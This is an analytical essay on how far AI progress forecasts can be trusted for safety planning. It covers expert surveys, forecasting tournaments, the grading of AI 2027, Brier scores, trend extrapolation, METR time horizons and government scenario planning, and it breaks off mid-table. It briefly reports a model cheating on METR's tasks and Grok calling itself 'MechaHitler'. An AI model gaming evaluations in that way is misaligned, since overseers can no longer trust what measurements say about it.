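The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The best score for 2026 cannot be lower than that, so the 2026 forecast was too low, and AI reached the 2030 figure about five years early.

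The miss looks larger in percentages than it was, because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out beneath the institute's post. GPT-5.2 solved five and the experts' forecast of 14% corresponds to about two, so they were wrong by about three problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four leading models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The question is also scored on the best result by any model, so a lucky run can raise the score but an unlucky one can't lower it.

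In spring 2026 the panel forecast the longest time horizon, at an 80% success rate, that METR would measure by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 hours among superforecasters and 3 hours among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

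That horizon had already passed the public's forecast and was 18 minutes short of the experts'. Even at its older rate of one doubling every seven months, it would grow by another 18 minutes in about a month, so the experts' forecast has probably proved too low as well. The experts were hardly sceptical about AI progress, since they had expected the horizon to more than double in eight months.

### Money, computing power and public concern

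Forecasters have done differently on questions other than test scores. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) analysed forecasts on 69 resolved questions, from a set that the funder Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019, and found no overall bias toward fast or slow progress. He checked where each result fell in the forecast distribution. If forecasts are calibrated, a tenth of results should fall below the 10th percentile, a tenth between the 10th and the 20th, and so on. The results as a whole were consistent with this pattern.

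But this balance came from errors that cancelled out. The forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated growth in computing power and the number of research papers. A planner who heard only that the forecasts were unbiased might rely on them for any of these quantities and be misled on most. Some of the questions were also poor measures of AI progress. For example, the computing questions covered supercomputers that mostly run scientific simulations and sometimes lack the chips used to train AI.

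Prieto also gave the forecasts a log score, which is higher when the forecaster placed a higher probability on what happened. A forecast that treats every value in the allowed range as equally likely scores zero. The AI forecasts averaged 0.70, much worse than the average of 2.17 for all Metaculus questions of this type, despite the prize money. Metaculus's good record on other subjects is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on AI. Forecasts about two years ahead did no worse than those less than a year ahead.

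The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, surveyed 421 people about what would happen by the end of 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts and the results that Epoch AI reports.

| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research problems, where 1 is a human expert's score | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
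| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: professional cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

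Two starting values have a later figure because OpenAI's o3 model raised the record soon after the survey opened. The forecasters predicted benchmark scores much more accurately than the Hypermind group had in 2021. They were almost exactly right on two of the five benchmarks, too high on one and too low on two.

The respondents' largest error was on revenue. Part of the gap came from an outdated starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' actual revenue was about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling from the actual figure would have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. The respondents were AI enthusiasts, and they underestimated what customers would pay by nearly half, although people often assume that enthusiasts overestimate how useful AI will be. Ajeya Cotra,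 who placed third, made the same mistake. She wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

The forecasters also overestimated public concern, expecting a fivefold rise in the share of Americans who saw technology as the country's biggest problem. A government that counted on public alarm to help pass its safety budget would have found much less of it than forecast.

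People who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well in the survey as those who expected them later, so the results give planners no reason to prefer either group's dates.

### Detailed narratives

A written scenario is harder to score than a survey answer, because it makes many claims of unequal difficulty and usually gives no probabilities. In August 2021, more than three years before AI 2027 was published, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a blog post that described the next five years of AI year by year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got everything right apart from some exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, but he had predicted mid-2024. AI beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in late 2022, but he had predicted 2025. The wave of AI-generated propaganda that he expected did not appear.

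Even Kokotajlo, who is known for forecasting early dates, predicted two events two or three years too late, and he overestimated a harm. The praise came from Scott Alexander, who helped him write AI 2027 and so had an interest in his reputation. Alexander didn't count how many of the claims were right or ask how surprising they had been in 2021. The post is also famous partly because it did well, and equally detailed forecasts that failed have attracted less attention. It is good evidence that a careful person could foresee a lot about AI five years ahead, but weak evidence about how often such people succeed.

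*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's assessment of its own scenario, estimates that measurable progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It rates most of the scenario's descriptive claims as on pace.

Pace here means the time a scenario allowed for some amount of progress, divided by the time it took. OpenAI's valuation is a rough example. It was $300 billion in April 2025, when AI 2027 came out. AI 2027 predicted that leading AI companies would reach $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that valuation in October. The increase took about six months instead of two, so the pace was about a third of what was predicted. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion a year compared with $18 billion.

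The authors used the 65% figure to adjust their dates. In the scenario, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, during 2027. That year began 21 months after publication and ended 33 months after. At 65% of the pace, the 21 months become 32 and the 33 become 51, which moves the period to December 2027 through mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and research staff, and arrived at mid-2028 to mid-2030.

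These dates depend on how one averages the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as forecast. The authors averaged within each category first so that computing would not dominate, because they are less uncertain about how much computing power there will be than about what AI can do with it. If they had taken the median of all 15, they would have found a pace of 84%. Coding would then be fully automated by about May 2027, seven months earlier than at 65%, and superintelligence would arrive about a year earlier. The authors' reason is sensible, but planners who use the 65% figure should know that it depends on this choice of method.

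For METR's time horizon, it was unclear which of two trajectories counted as the prediction. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as a trajectory that the authors' model had produced in April 2025, but only 0.66 times as fast as the one in their published graph, which contained an error. A reader who had planned around the graph would therefore have found progress about a third slower than expected.

Progress on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up AI research, scored only 17%, which pulled the average down sharply. One of the graders said in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the score was so low mostly because the authors had revised their estimate of the starting level. When they wrote AI 2027, METR had not yet published an experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025. The AI Futures Project now thinks that uplift at the end of 2025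 was about as high as it had previously believed it was at the start of that year. The scenario may therefore have been roughly right about how fast uplift was growing but wrong about its level.

Later evidence has raised the estimated pace. The same grader said revenue had pulled further ahead of the scenario since the grading and valuation had roughly caught up. AI 2027 had put uplift at 1.9 by the end of 2026, which is close to the rough doubling of pace that METR's researchers reported from Anthropic in November. The two measures are not identical, and METR's estimate covers only one company. But if METR's estimate is about right, the prediction that did worst in early 2026 was close to schedule by the end of the year.

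*Checking in on AI-2027*, an earlier assessment written in autumn 2025, is more favorable and puts progress about one month behind the scenario. The scenario was then only six months old, so even at 65% of its pace the world would have been only about two months behind. Differences in pace are hard to see in the first year but can grow into gaps of years by the time they matter most.

The dates in AI 2027 were close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing, so the early evidence suggests that his central forecast was too fast. Most forecasters made the opposite error on benchmarks, partly because they started from different expectations. The Hypermind forecasters expected slow progress, but it was fast. AI 2027 predicted very fast progress and slightly overestimated it. It forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%. A planner therefore can't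 correct for bias by moving every AI forecast earlier, since this would increase some forecasters' errors.

The descriptive claims can be graded more generously. The authors imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and they acknowledge that the real lead was more like zero to two months. They also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", and counted this as correct. One reader objected that he had taken this to mean retraining every day or week. Both readings fit the text, so the claim could hardly be wrong. Other claims were already true when published, as the authors admit in at least one case.

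### Forecasts of harm

None of these results measures how well anyone can forecast the harm that AI will do. The closest attempt is a set of questions in the AI Digest survey about the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its models before release. All three ratings in the questions rose. Respondents had given a 60% chance that the cybersecurity rating would rise from low to medium, a 65% chance that the rating for acting autonomously would do the same, and a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise from medium to high.

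The Brier score measures such forecasts by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here it is

(0.40² + 0.35² + 0.70²) / 3 ≈ 0.26.

Lower scores are better, and the forecasters did slightly worse than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.25. But three questions are far too few to judge them by. Events given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten, so the rise in the biological rating doesn't by itself prove the forecasters wrong. Their reasoning is more informative, because many doubted that AI could give real help to people without expert training who wanted to build such weapons, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 can.

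The questions also depended on OpenAI's judgement of its own products. Nobody could score the answers to a fourth question, on persuasion, because OpenAI dropped that category from its framework in April 2025. A high rating means that a model could help someone do harm, not that anyone has used it to do so.

The scenarios contain a few predictions about incidents, with mixed results. The wave of propaganda that Kokotajlo predicted did not come. AI 2027 predicted that chatbots would no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, unless users provoked them. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". The authors call this a potential counterexample but aren't sure how far it counts, because users had prompted some of the behaviour.

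For the government with its response team, the most relevant result is Cybench, where AI beat the median forecast by 20 percentage points. Epoch AI suggests two reasons for the miss. Some forecasters called the problems hard without checking how fast scores were rising. Others thought companies would avoid reporting high hacking scores because these would bring more scrutiny. If government analysts reason in the same ways, they will also expect AI to develop hacking capability later than it does.

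But Cybench consists of competition problems, which differ from a real hospital's defences. To know when its team will be needed, the government would have to forecast how often AI systems will break into real networks, how much damage they will do and how much of it a trained team could prevent. None of the tournaments and surveys scored so far included questions about these.

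## What track record would justify planning on a point estimate?

A planner who works from a single date is trusting that the forecaster's usual error is small, and only earlier forecasts with known outcomes can justify that trust. Those forecasts must have addressed questions with clear answers, of the same kind as the one the planner now faces, and looked as far ahead. There must be enough independent forecasts to rule out luck, and they must have been more accurate than a simple extension of the trend. The process behind the trend must still work as it did then. Finally, the remaining error must be small enough that the plan would still work if the date were wrong by that much.

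No current AI forecast meets all seven. But a forecast can meet most of them in part, and a planner who knows where it falls short can better judge how it is likely to go wrong.

### Clear questions of the right kind

Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AI will be able to attack hospitals on its own by 2029. Nobody can score this without deciding how much human help the system may have, what counts as a successful attack, and whether a test on a copy of a hospital's network is enough. According to *How feasible is long range forecasting*, an essay from the funder Open Philanthropy, past long-range forecasts were often too imprecise to assess, and few stated a degree of confidence. Even a precise forecast can't be checked if the agency that collected the relevant figures stops collecting them, or if the figures are secret, like the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

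The Forecasting Research Institute asks when most of its expert panel will agree that AGI exists. This question will have a clear answer, but the answer will depend partly on the experts' future opinions. If they keep raising their standards as AI improves, a forecaster could be right about the technology and still score poorly.

Benchmarks give clear numbers, but AI companies can influence them. Sarma and colleagues describe how OpenAI paid for the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's results. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 tuned for conversation in a public ranking, and that version differed substantially from the model it released. A forecaster who predicts such scores correctly may be good at predicting how hard companies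 will work on a test, but that skill is of little use to a government worried about hospitals.

The track record also has to cover the same kind of question as the forecast being used. A good record on next year's test scores is little evidence that a forecaster can predict the arrival of AGI, which is further off and harder to define. Many people would accept this about AGI but forget that it also applies to narrower questions. No scored tournament has covered real intrusions, but the government could begin a record by asking forecasters every three months how many confirmed break-ins AI systems will carry out with little human help, and how much those break-ins will cost. The record would take years to build, which is a reason to start before the answers matter.

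### Scores and calibration

Because the Brier score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who says 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. The square rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but states f, the score they expect is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f²,

which is lowest when f = p. If the score were the plain gap, without the square, a forecaster who believed 70% would do best to say 100%.

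Calibration is only one part of the Brier score, and on its own it is easy to achieve. A forecaster who knew that 12% of some group of countries would change their status could say 12% for every country. This forecaster would be perfectly calibrated and would not have told anyone which countries to watch. Statisticians therefore split the average score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error + uncertainty − resolution.

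Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen. Resolution is higher when the forecaster gives different probabilities to different cases and the outcomes differ accordingly.

Planners who check only calibration can miss a difference in forecasting skill. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored predictions from 1988 and 1997 about which countries would openly become nuclear powers in the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists on nuclear weapons averaged 0.034 and other forecasters 0.057, where lower is better. The two groups' calibration errors were almost the same, at 0.002 and 0.003. The specialists did better because their resolution was 0.046, twice the other group's 0.023.

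A bare date such as "AGI in 2030" has no probability attached, so nobody can check its calibration. But if the forecaster has given many dates in the past, a planner can measure how far each one missed and use the spread of misses as the distribution that the forecaster left out.

### How many forecasts are enough?

Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance to each of n independent events. Luck alone moves the share that happen by a standard error of

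√(0.7 × 0.3 / n).

For events forecast at 70%, the standard error of the observed frequency is about 10 percentage points with 20 forecasts and about 3 with 200. Twenty forecasts are a weak test because a forecaster whose "70%" events happen only 55% of the time would still see 14 or more out of 20 happen about one time in eight, and would then look perfectly calibrated or even underconfident.

AI forecasts are also far from independent, since one advance can settle many questions at once. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of ρ, then n forecasts are worth only

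n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Suppose ρ is 0.3. Twenty forecasts are then worth three, and 200 are worth slightly more than three. The standard error stays at about 25 points however many benchmarks the organisers add. An impressive total of resolved questions can therefore hide a very small number of tests.

A track record improves more by covering more years than by adding more questions. But AI forecasting tournaments only began producing results in 2022, so the record covers about five years. Separate tests of long-range forecasts accumulate even more slowly, because a ten-year forecast from 2000 and another from 2001 share nine of their ten years. Ten separate tests of ten-year forecasts about one technology would take a century.

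### How error grows with distance

One way to avoid the wait is to test a forecasting method on many technologies at once. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer and many industrial chemicals. For each past year, they forecast later costs using only the trend over the previous few years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead.

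Their model treats progress as a steady trend with a surprise each year:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ.

Here y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change and n is the surprise, whose variance is K². The forecast simply continues the average rate of the past m years, and it can go wrong in two ways. New surprises add up, which after t years contributes tK² to the variance of the error. The forecaster has also estimated the rate from only m years of data, so the estimate has a variance of K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by t, which contributes t²K²/m. Together, the variance of the error is

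K² × (t + t²/m).

The table gives the typical error, the square root of this variance, as a multiple of one year's typical surprise.

| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 33 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 5.7 |

When a forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back, error in the estimated rate of progress adds more to the forecast's error than all the new surprises combined. A good record on one-year forecasts is therefore not evidence that ten-year forecasts will be as accurate. With five years of data, the typical error at ten years is five times as large as at one year.

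In the back-tests, errors grew as forecasts looked further ahead, much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would have been if each year's surprise were independent of the last. A planner who assumes independence will draw a range about 30% too narrow. Errors fell as Farmer and Lafond extended the history they used from four years to as many as 16, which suggests that the rates of progress were fairly stable.

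Even a stable trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. Farmer and Lafond had 33 years of solar panel prices, which had fallen by about 10% a year, yet they still gave a 5% chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. They warn that point forecasts can be dangerous when uncertainty is large and people take them too seriously.

The results may also slightly overstate the accuracy of trend forecasts, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had not clearly improved. One of those was nuclear power, whose costs rose, and a planner in 1970 wouldn't have known to exclude it.

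### Why a forecaster should beat the trend

If an expert can't forecast better than a simple extrapolation of the past trend, the planner should use the extrapolation. It takes almost no effort, it isn't influenced by a forecaster's stake in the answer, and anyone can measure its past errors. By contrast, experts underestimated the cost of American nuclear power by a factor of about three for several decades.

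Wright's law, a popular alternative to extrapolating technology costs over time, predicts them from the total number of units produced. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that Wright's law did only slightly better. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Methods for forecasting AGI may also share mistakes, since most share data and assumptions, so their agreement on a date may be weaker evidence than planners sometimes assume.

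Experts could be most valuable when the trend is about to change, because that is when it matters most to forecast better than the trend does. Someone inside an AI company may know that a new training method works before any benchmark shows it. But a planner can only tell such a person from a lucky guesser by checking how often they were right when their forecasts departed from the trend.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

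The study by Tetlock and colleagues is one of the few that cover as long a span as the AGI forecasts. Besides nuclear weapons, the 1997 forecasters considered which countries' borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The table compares their average Brier scores with those of a simple baseline that assigned every case the frequency at which such changes actually occurred. The baseline has an unfair advantage because nobody knew those frequencies beforehand.

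| Years ahead | Nuclear weapons: forecasters | Nuclear weapons: rival | Borders: forecasters | Borders: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The forecasters beat the rival at 25 years on both subjects, so long-range forecasting is not hopeless. But their advantage was 30% on nuclear weapons and only 12% on borders, and errors on borders grew about two and a half times as fast. Specialists did better than other forecasters on nuclear weapons, but their expertise made no difference on borders.

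Nuclear proliferation should be easier to forecast over a long period than secession. A nuclear weapons programme takes years and needs reactors or enrichment plants, and a specialist can learn which countries have them, while a secession can depend on one election or one battle. By analogy, long-range forecasts of the computing power available for AI should hold up better than forecasts of what AI will be able to do with it, because data centres take a long time to build and a new training method may not.

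The evidence is thin, however. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. Over the whole period, just three countries on the list openly became nuclear powers: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues also deliberately chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a chance of doing well. They say that any predictability they found came from asking easy questions in a calm period of history.

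Sceptics think forecasting over decades is futile, while "meliorists" think skill survives in some areas. The meliorists argue that anyone who gives the best forecasters no weight must be certain that the past has become useless as a guide. The sceptics worry more that a number will give false reassurance by making the unknowable look known. A safety planner can accept both points, and should give the best forecasters some weight but not disband the response team because of their forecasts.

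Choosing forecasters by their scores can mislead when the event is a rare catastrophe, because whoever gives it the lowest probability scores best for as long as it doesn't happen. In the study, the specialists in 1997 gave a 5% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, and the others gave 13%. No attack came, so the specialists scored better. If one had come, their Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions because it penalizes a forecaster much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

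### How much error can the decision bear?

A planner who knows a forecaster's typical error can turn a single forecast date into a cautious deadline. Suppose the government's team will be ready at the end of 2029, and a forecaster expects the dangerous capability in mid-2031. If the forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, there is a 10% chance that the capability will arrive more than 1.28 standard deviations before the forecast date. A standard deviation of six months puts that 10th percentile in late 2030, after the team is ready, but a standard deviation of two years puts it around the end of 2028, a year before the team is ready.

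The forecast is the same in both cases, and only the record behind it differs. This is the best argument for scoring forecasters. A record has to show how wrong a forecaster usually is, so that the planner can leave enough room for error, but it doesn't have to show that the forecaster is nearly always right.

A consistent bias does less damage than inconsistent errors. If a forecaster's dates are always two years too late, the planner can subtract two years. The nuclear cost estimates would have been useful to anyone who knew to multiply them by three. But a planner can correct for a bias only after seeing it persist, and errors in AI forecasting have gone in different directions.

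### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon looks like a good candidate for a point estimate, because it has a clear unit and has grown steadily enough for forecasters to extend it. In February 2026 the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours at a 50% success rate. A planner might ask when it will reach 167 hours, which is a working month. That takes

log₂(167 / 12) ≈ 3.8 doublings.

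| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR's data since 2024 | 11 months | January 2027 |
| 131 days | METR's data since 2023 | 16 months | June 2027 |
| 207 days | Roughly the rate since 2019 | 26 months | April 2028 |

The three dates come from one organisation's measurements and differ only in how much past data they use. Forecasters have to use judgement to choose among such rates. In the spring, the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo and Lifland had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to about four. Over 3.8 doublings, that change alone makes the date six months earlier.

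A longer history makes the estimated rate more reliable only if the rate has stayed the same. If progress sped up in 2024, the older data don't reflect the current rate. Dropping them leaves about two years of data, which makes the t²/m term in Farmer and Lafond's formula large. The rate may also change again, since METR's researchers think AI models are already speeding up the work at Anthropic.

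Other fast-moving technologies give a rough idea of the error to expect. In Farmer and Lafond's data, a year's progress typically differed from the average by about half for transistors and by almost the full average for DNA sequencing. A two-year forecast based on seven years of data would typically be off by about nine months for transistors and 19 for sequencing, or about 13 and 27 months after allowing for correlation between one year's deviation and the next. AI progress could turn out smoother than either, although Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies tend to be more erratic, and METR's time horizon has grown faster than anything in their data improved.

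Measurement has become a larger problem than the rate. METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated. Going from 11 to 270 hours takes 4.6 doublings, which is more than the entire increase the planner wanted to forecast. The model has already passed the working month on the highest count but hasn't reached the 12-hour starting point on the lowest.

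A forecast of 40 hours for this model would have been far too high or far too low, and more skill could not have helped the forecaster. METR also considers any figure above 16 hours unreliable with its present set of tasks. The forecasts therefore depend on tests that have yet to be built. To measure a horizon of 167 hours properly, METR would need many tasks that take skilled people weeks, and it would have to pay people to do them.

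Some decisions don't depend on which date in the table is right. A government that started setting up its team in early 2026 and needed three years would be late for all three dates. But a company that started then and needed 15 months to improve its security would be ready for two of them and late for one, so it shouldn't treat METR's trend as a single date.

### Which current forecasts come closest?

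Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence about the path to AGI as high, medium or low in robustness, meaning how consistent and independent the evidence is. They state that the ratings don't measure how accurately the evidence predicts dates. The table lists their ratings beside the condition where each kind of forecast seems weakest.

| Forecast or signal | Rating | Weakest condition |
|---|---|---|
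| Growth in computing power for training | High | Same kind: computing power is not an ability |
| Investment in AI | High | Independence: the biggest investors also make the boldest forecasts |
| AGI forecasts moving earlier | High | Clear answers: nobody can score a revision yet |
| Continued gains from larger models | Medium | Stable process: a new design could end the pattern |
| Specific dates for AGI | Low | Nearly all of them |
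| Effects on jobs and growth | Low | Stable process: nobody knows how fast firms will adopt AI |

Computing power is the strongest candidate of these for a point estimate. Companies order chips and start building data centres well before they use them, so part of next year's supply is already on order or under construction. But the computing power used to train the leading models has grown between fourfold and sixfold a year since 2010. Over three years, the low rate multiplies it by 64 and the high rate by 216. The forecasters Prieto studied also overestimated this growth, so a planner should still want a range for forecasts more than a year or two ahead.

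The high rating for the movement of AGI forecasts is harder to defend. Experts, forecasting platforms and modellers have all shifted toward earlier dates, and Sarma and colleagues count this as agreement among independent methods. But they also warn in the same report that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If everyone has reacted to the same few AI models, the shift is one observation counted several times. The shift is a reason to review a plan, but planners can't use it to choose a date.

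The Epoch Capabilities Index, which isn't in the table, provides the best case for using a single number. Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale, so it can compare models that took different tests. Because the index doesn't rely on any single test, it can keep rising after models reach the top score on an older one. Using data up to the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. Adding 13 months of growth at that rate gives about 166 for September 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167 that month.

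This is a mild test, because it covers only one year and a few of those months were also used to estimate the rate. The index has also had one large break in its trend. Progress after April 2024 was nearly twice as fast as before, so anyone who had extended the older trend from early 2024 would have been badly wrong. Still, a planner could reasonably use one number for next year's best score and expect to miss by only a few points.

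### Why a predictable index gives no date for a dangerous ability

Safety planners seldom care what the best score will be. The government wants to know when AI will be able to break into a hospital's computers, and to get a date from the index it would need to know the score at which this becomes possible. Suppose its advisers put that score between 175 and 205. If the best score is now 167 and rises by exactly 15 points a year, AI will reach the threshold in six months to two and a half years. Even a perfect forecast of the index would therefore leave the date uncertain by two years.

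The threshold is hard to find because AI systems have uneven abilities. A model may write expert code and fail at simple physical reasoning, and two models with the same overall score can have different strengths. Training a model mainly on security work could make it a dangerous attacker with hardly any change in the index, while training it on medicine could raise its score without improving its hacking.

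An AI's abilities can also appear more suddenly than its scores on individual steps suggest. Suppose an attack on a hospital has 20 steps, all of which must succeed. If the AI completes each step 90% of the time, the whole attack works about 12% of the time. At 95% per step it works 36% of the time, and at 99% it works 82% of the time. Modest progress on single steps can therefore take attacks from mostly failing to mostly succeeding. Sarma and colleagues describe research in which apparent jumps in AI ability disappeared when researchers switched to a finer measure. That is reassuring for forecasting the finer measure, but less so for a hospital, because the attacker gains nothing by completing only 19 of the 20 steps.

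Planners could test each new model directly on realistic attacks and also record its index score. After several generations of models, they would have some idea of how index scores relate to performance on the attacks. They would then need a new track record for forecasts of that performance before they could rely on a predicted date.

### Forecasts that change what happens

All of this assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, but people act on forecasts. The standard example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, which the industry adopted as its schedule. Firms expected to lose to competitors if they fell behind, and Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

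A self-fulfilling forecast such as Moore's law can be an excellent basis for planning, because thousands of engineers are working to make it come true. But its good record reflects the industry's determination as well as Moore's understanding of chips, so the record is a reliable guide only while companies can still afford the effort. If the next doubling costs more than customers will pay, the forecast may fail after decades of success, and its past accuracy would have given no warning.

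AI forecasts may also influence the outcomes they predict. If investors believe that AGI is close, they pay for more computing power, which brings it closer. Forecasts of slow progress can reduce investment and slow the work down. A forecaster with a large audience therefore has to consider how their prediction could affect the outcome. When predictions of fast progress come true, a planner can't tell how much of their accuracy came from foresight and how much from the predictions' own influence.

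Warnings tend to hurt a forecaster's record when people act on them. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that AI-run attacks will shut down a hospital next year. The government believes this, pays for emergency protection, and no hospital shuts down. The forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.16, while a rival who said 2% and persuaded nobody gets 0.0004. Lower scores are better, so the rival looks far more accurate, even though the first forecaster's warning may have kept patients safe. A government that chose its advisers by these scores would gradually replace people who gave useful warnings with people who gave none.

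Forecasters can avoid part of this problem by making conditional forecasts, for example 40% if the government does nothing and 5% if it pays for protection. Sarma and colleagues recommend this form because it also shows officials what their decision would change. But only one of the two conditions will come about, and nobody can score the forecast for the other. The AI Futures Project's dates are also conditional, because they assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. If governments do slow it down, partly because the dates frightened them, nobody will be able to score those forecasts.

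The government can recover some of the missing evidence. It can roughly compare its hospitals with those in countries that took no precautions, though those countries may differ in other ways. It can also score forecasts of things its defences affect less, such as how many attacks AI systems attempt, or how often they succeed against an unprotected copy of a hospital network. If attempts rise as the forecaster predicted and the hospitals stay open, the government has some reason to trust the next warning and to keep paying for the team.

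## How are AI scenarios built, and do they improve preparation?

Scenarios are attractive to a government that can't get a reliable date for AI attacks on hospitals, because a scenario used only to test a plan doesn't need a record of accurate predictions. But the government still has to ask whether testing a plan this way leaves it better prepared. Planners have used scenarios for about seventy years, based mostly on experience rather than experiments.

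Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, wrote some of the first scenarios in the 1950s. American officials had thought hard about how to deter a nuclear war, but much less about what they would do if deterrence failed. Kahn described step by step how a war might begin, escalate and end, and what the survivors would face. He borrowed the word "scenario" from the film industry. His stories drew attention to the moments when someone would have to decide what to do, which a casualty forecast does not show.

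Pierre Wack brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell around 1970. In two 1985 *Harvard Business Review* articles, he recalled that his first scenarios failed because they only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers learned nothing they could act on. For the next set, he looked at what the oil-producing countries wanted. Some already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground and let the price rise. Shell's managers expected plenty of cheap oil, and Wack's team showed them that this would require three separate, extremely unlikely developments. The price of oil roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

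At Shell, Wack wanted to change how managers thought the oil market worked, so that they would recognise events sooner. Shell is the usual example of success with scenarios, but that account comes largely from its own planners, and nobody knows how the company would have done without scenarios.

### How the British government built its scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) drew on more than 70 experts. Officials wrote it quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and chose five uncertainties that would strongly affect the future of AI: how capable it becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how much countries cooperate.

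For each of five uncertainties, the officials described two extremes that the world might plausibly reach by 2030, which gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They then compared each outcome with every other and rejected combinations containing outcomes that made no sense together. Each incompatible pair rules out eight of the 32, because any two outcomes from different uncertainties appear together in a quarter of the combinations. In the updated set, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), 13 combinations survived, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. Because the five were chosen this way, they are not a random sample of possible futures, and a plan that works in four of them doesn't have an 80% chance of working.

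All the scenarios leave out action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policy and see what it changes. The first set also left out any largely favourable future, because most of the experts thought good outcomes would require intervention. Officials therefore could not use it to see the downsides of a precaution in a world where things mostly go well.

The June 2026 update adds a more hopeful scenario, Augmented Growth, and treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI. Across the five scenarios, AI progress slows, continues at its present rate, or takes off. The table shows their scores from 1 to 5, where 5 means the most capable AI, the widest access, the best security, and so on.

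| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
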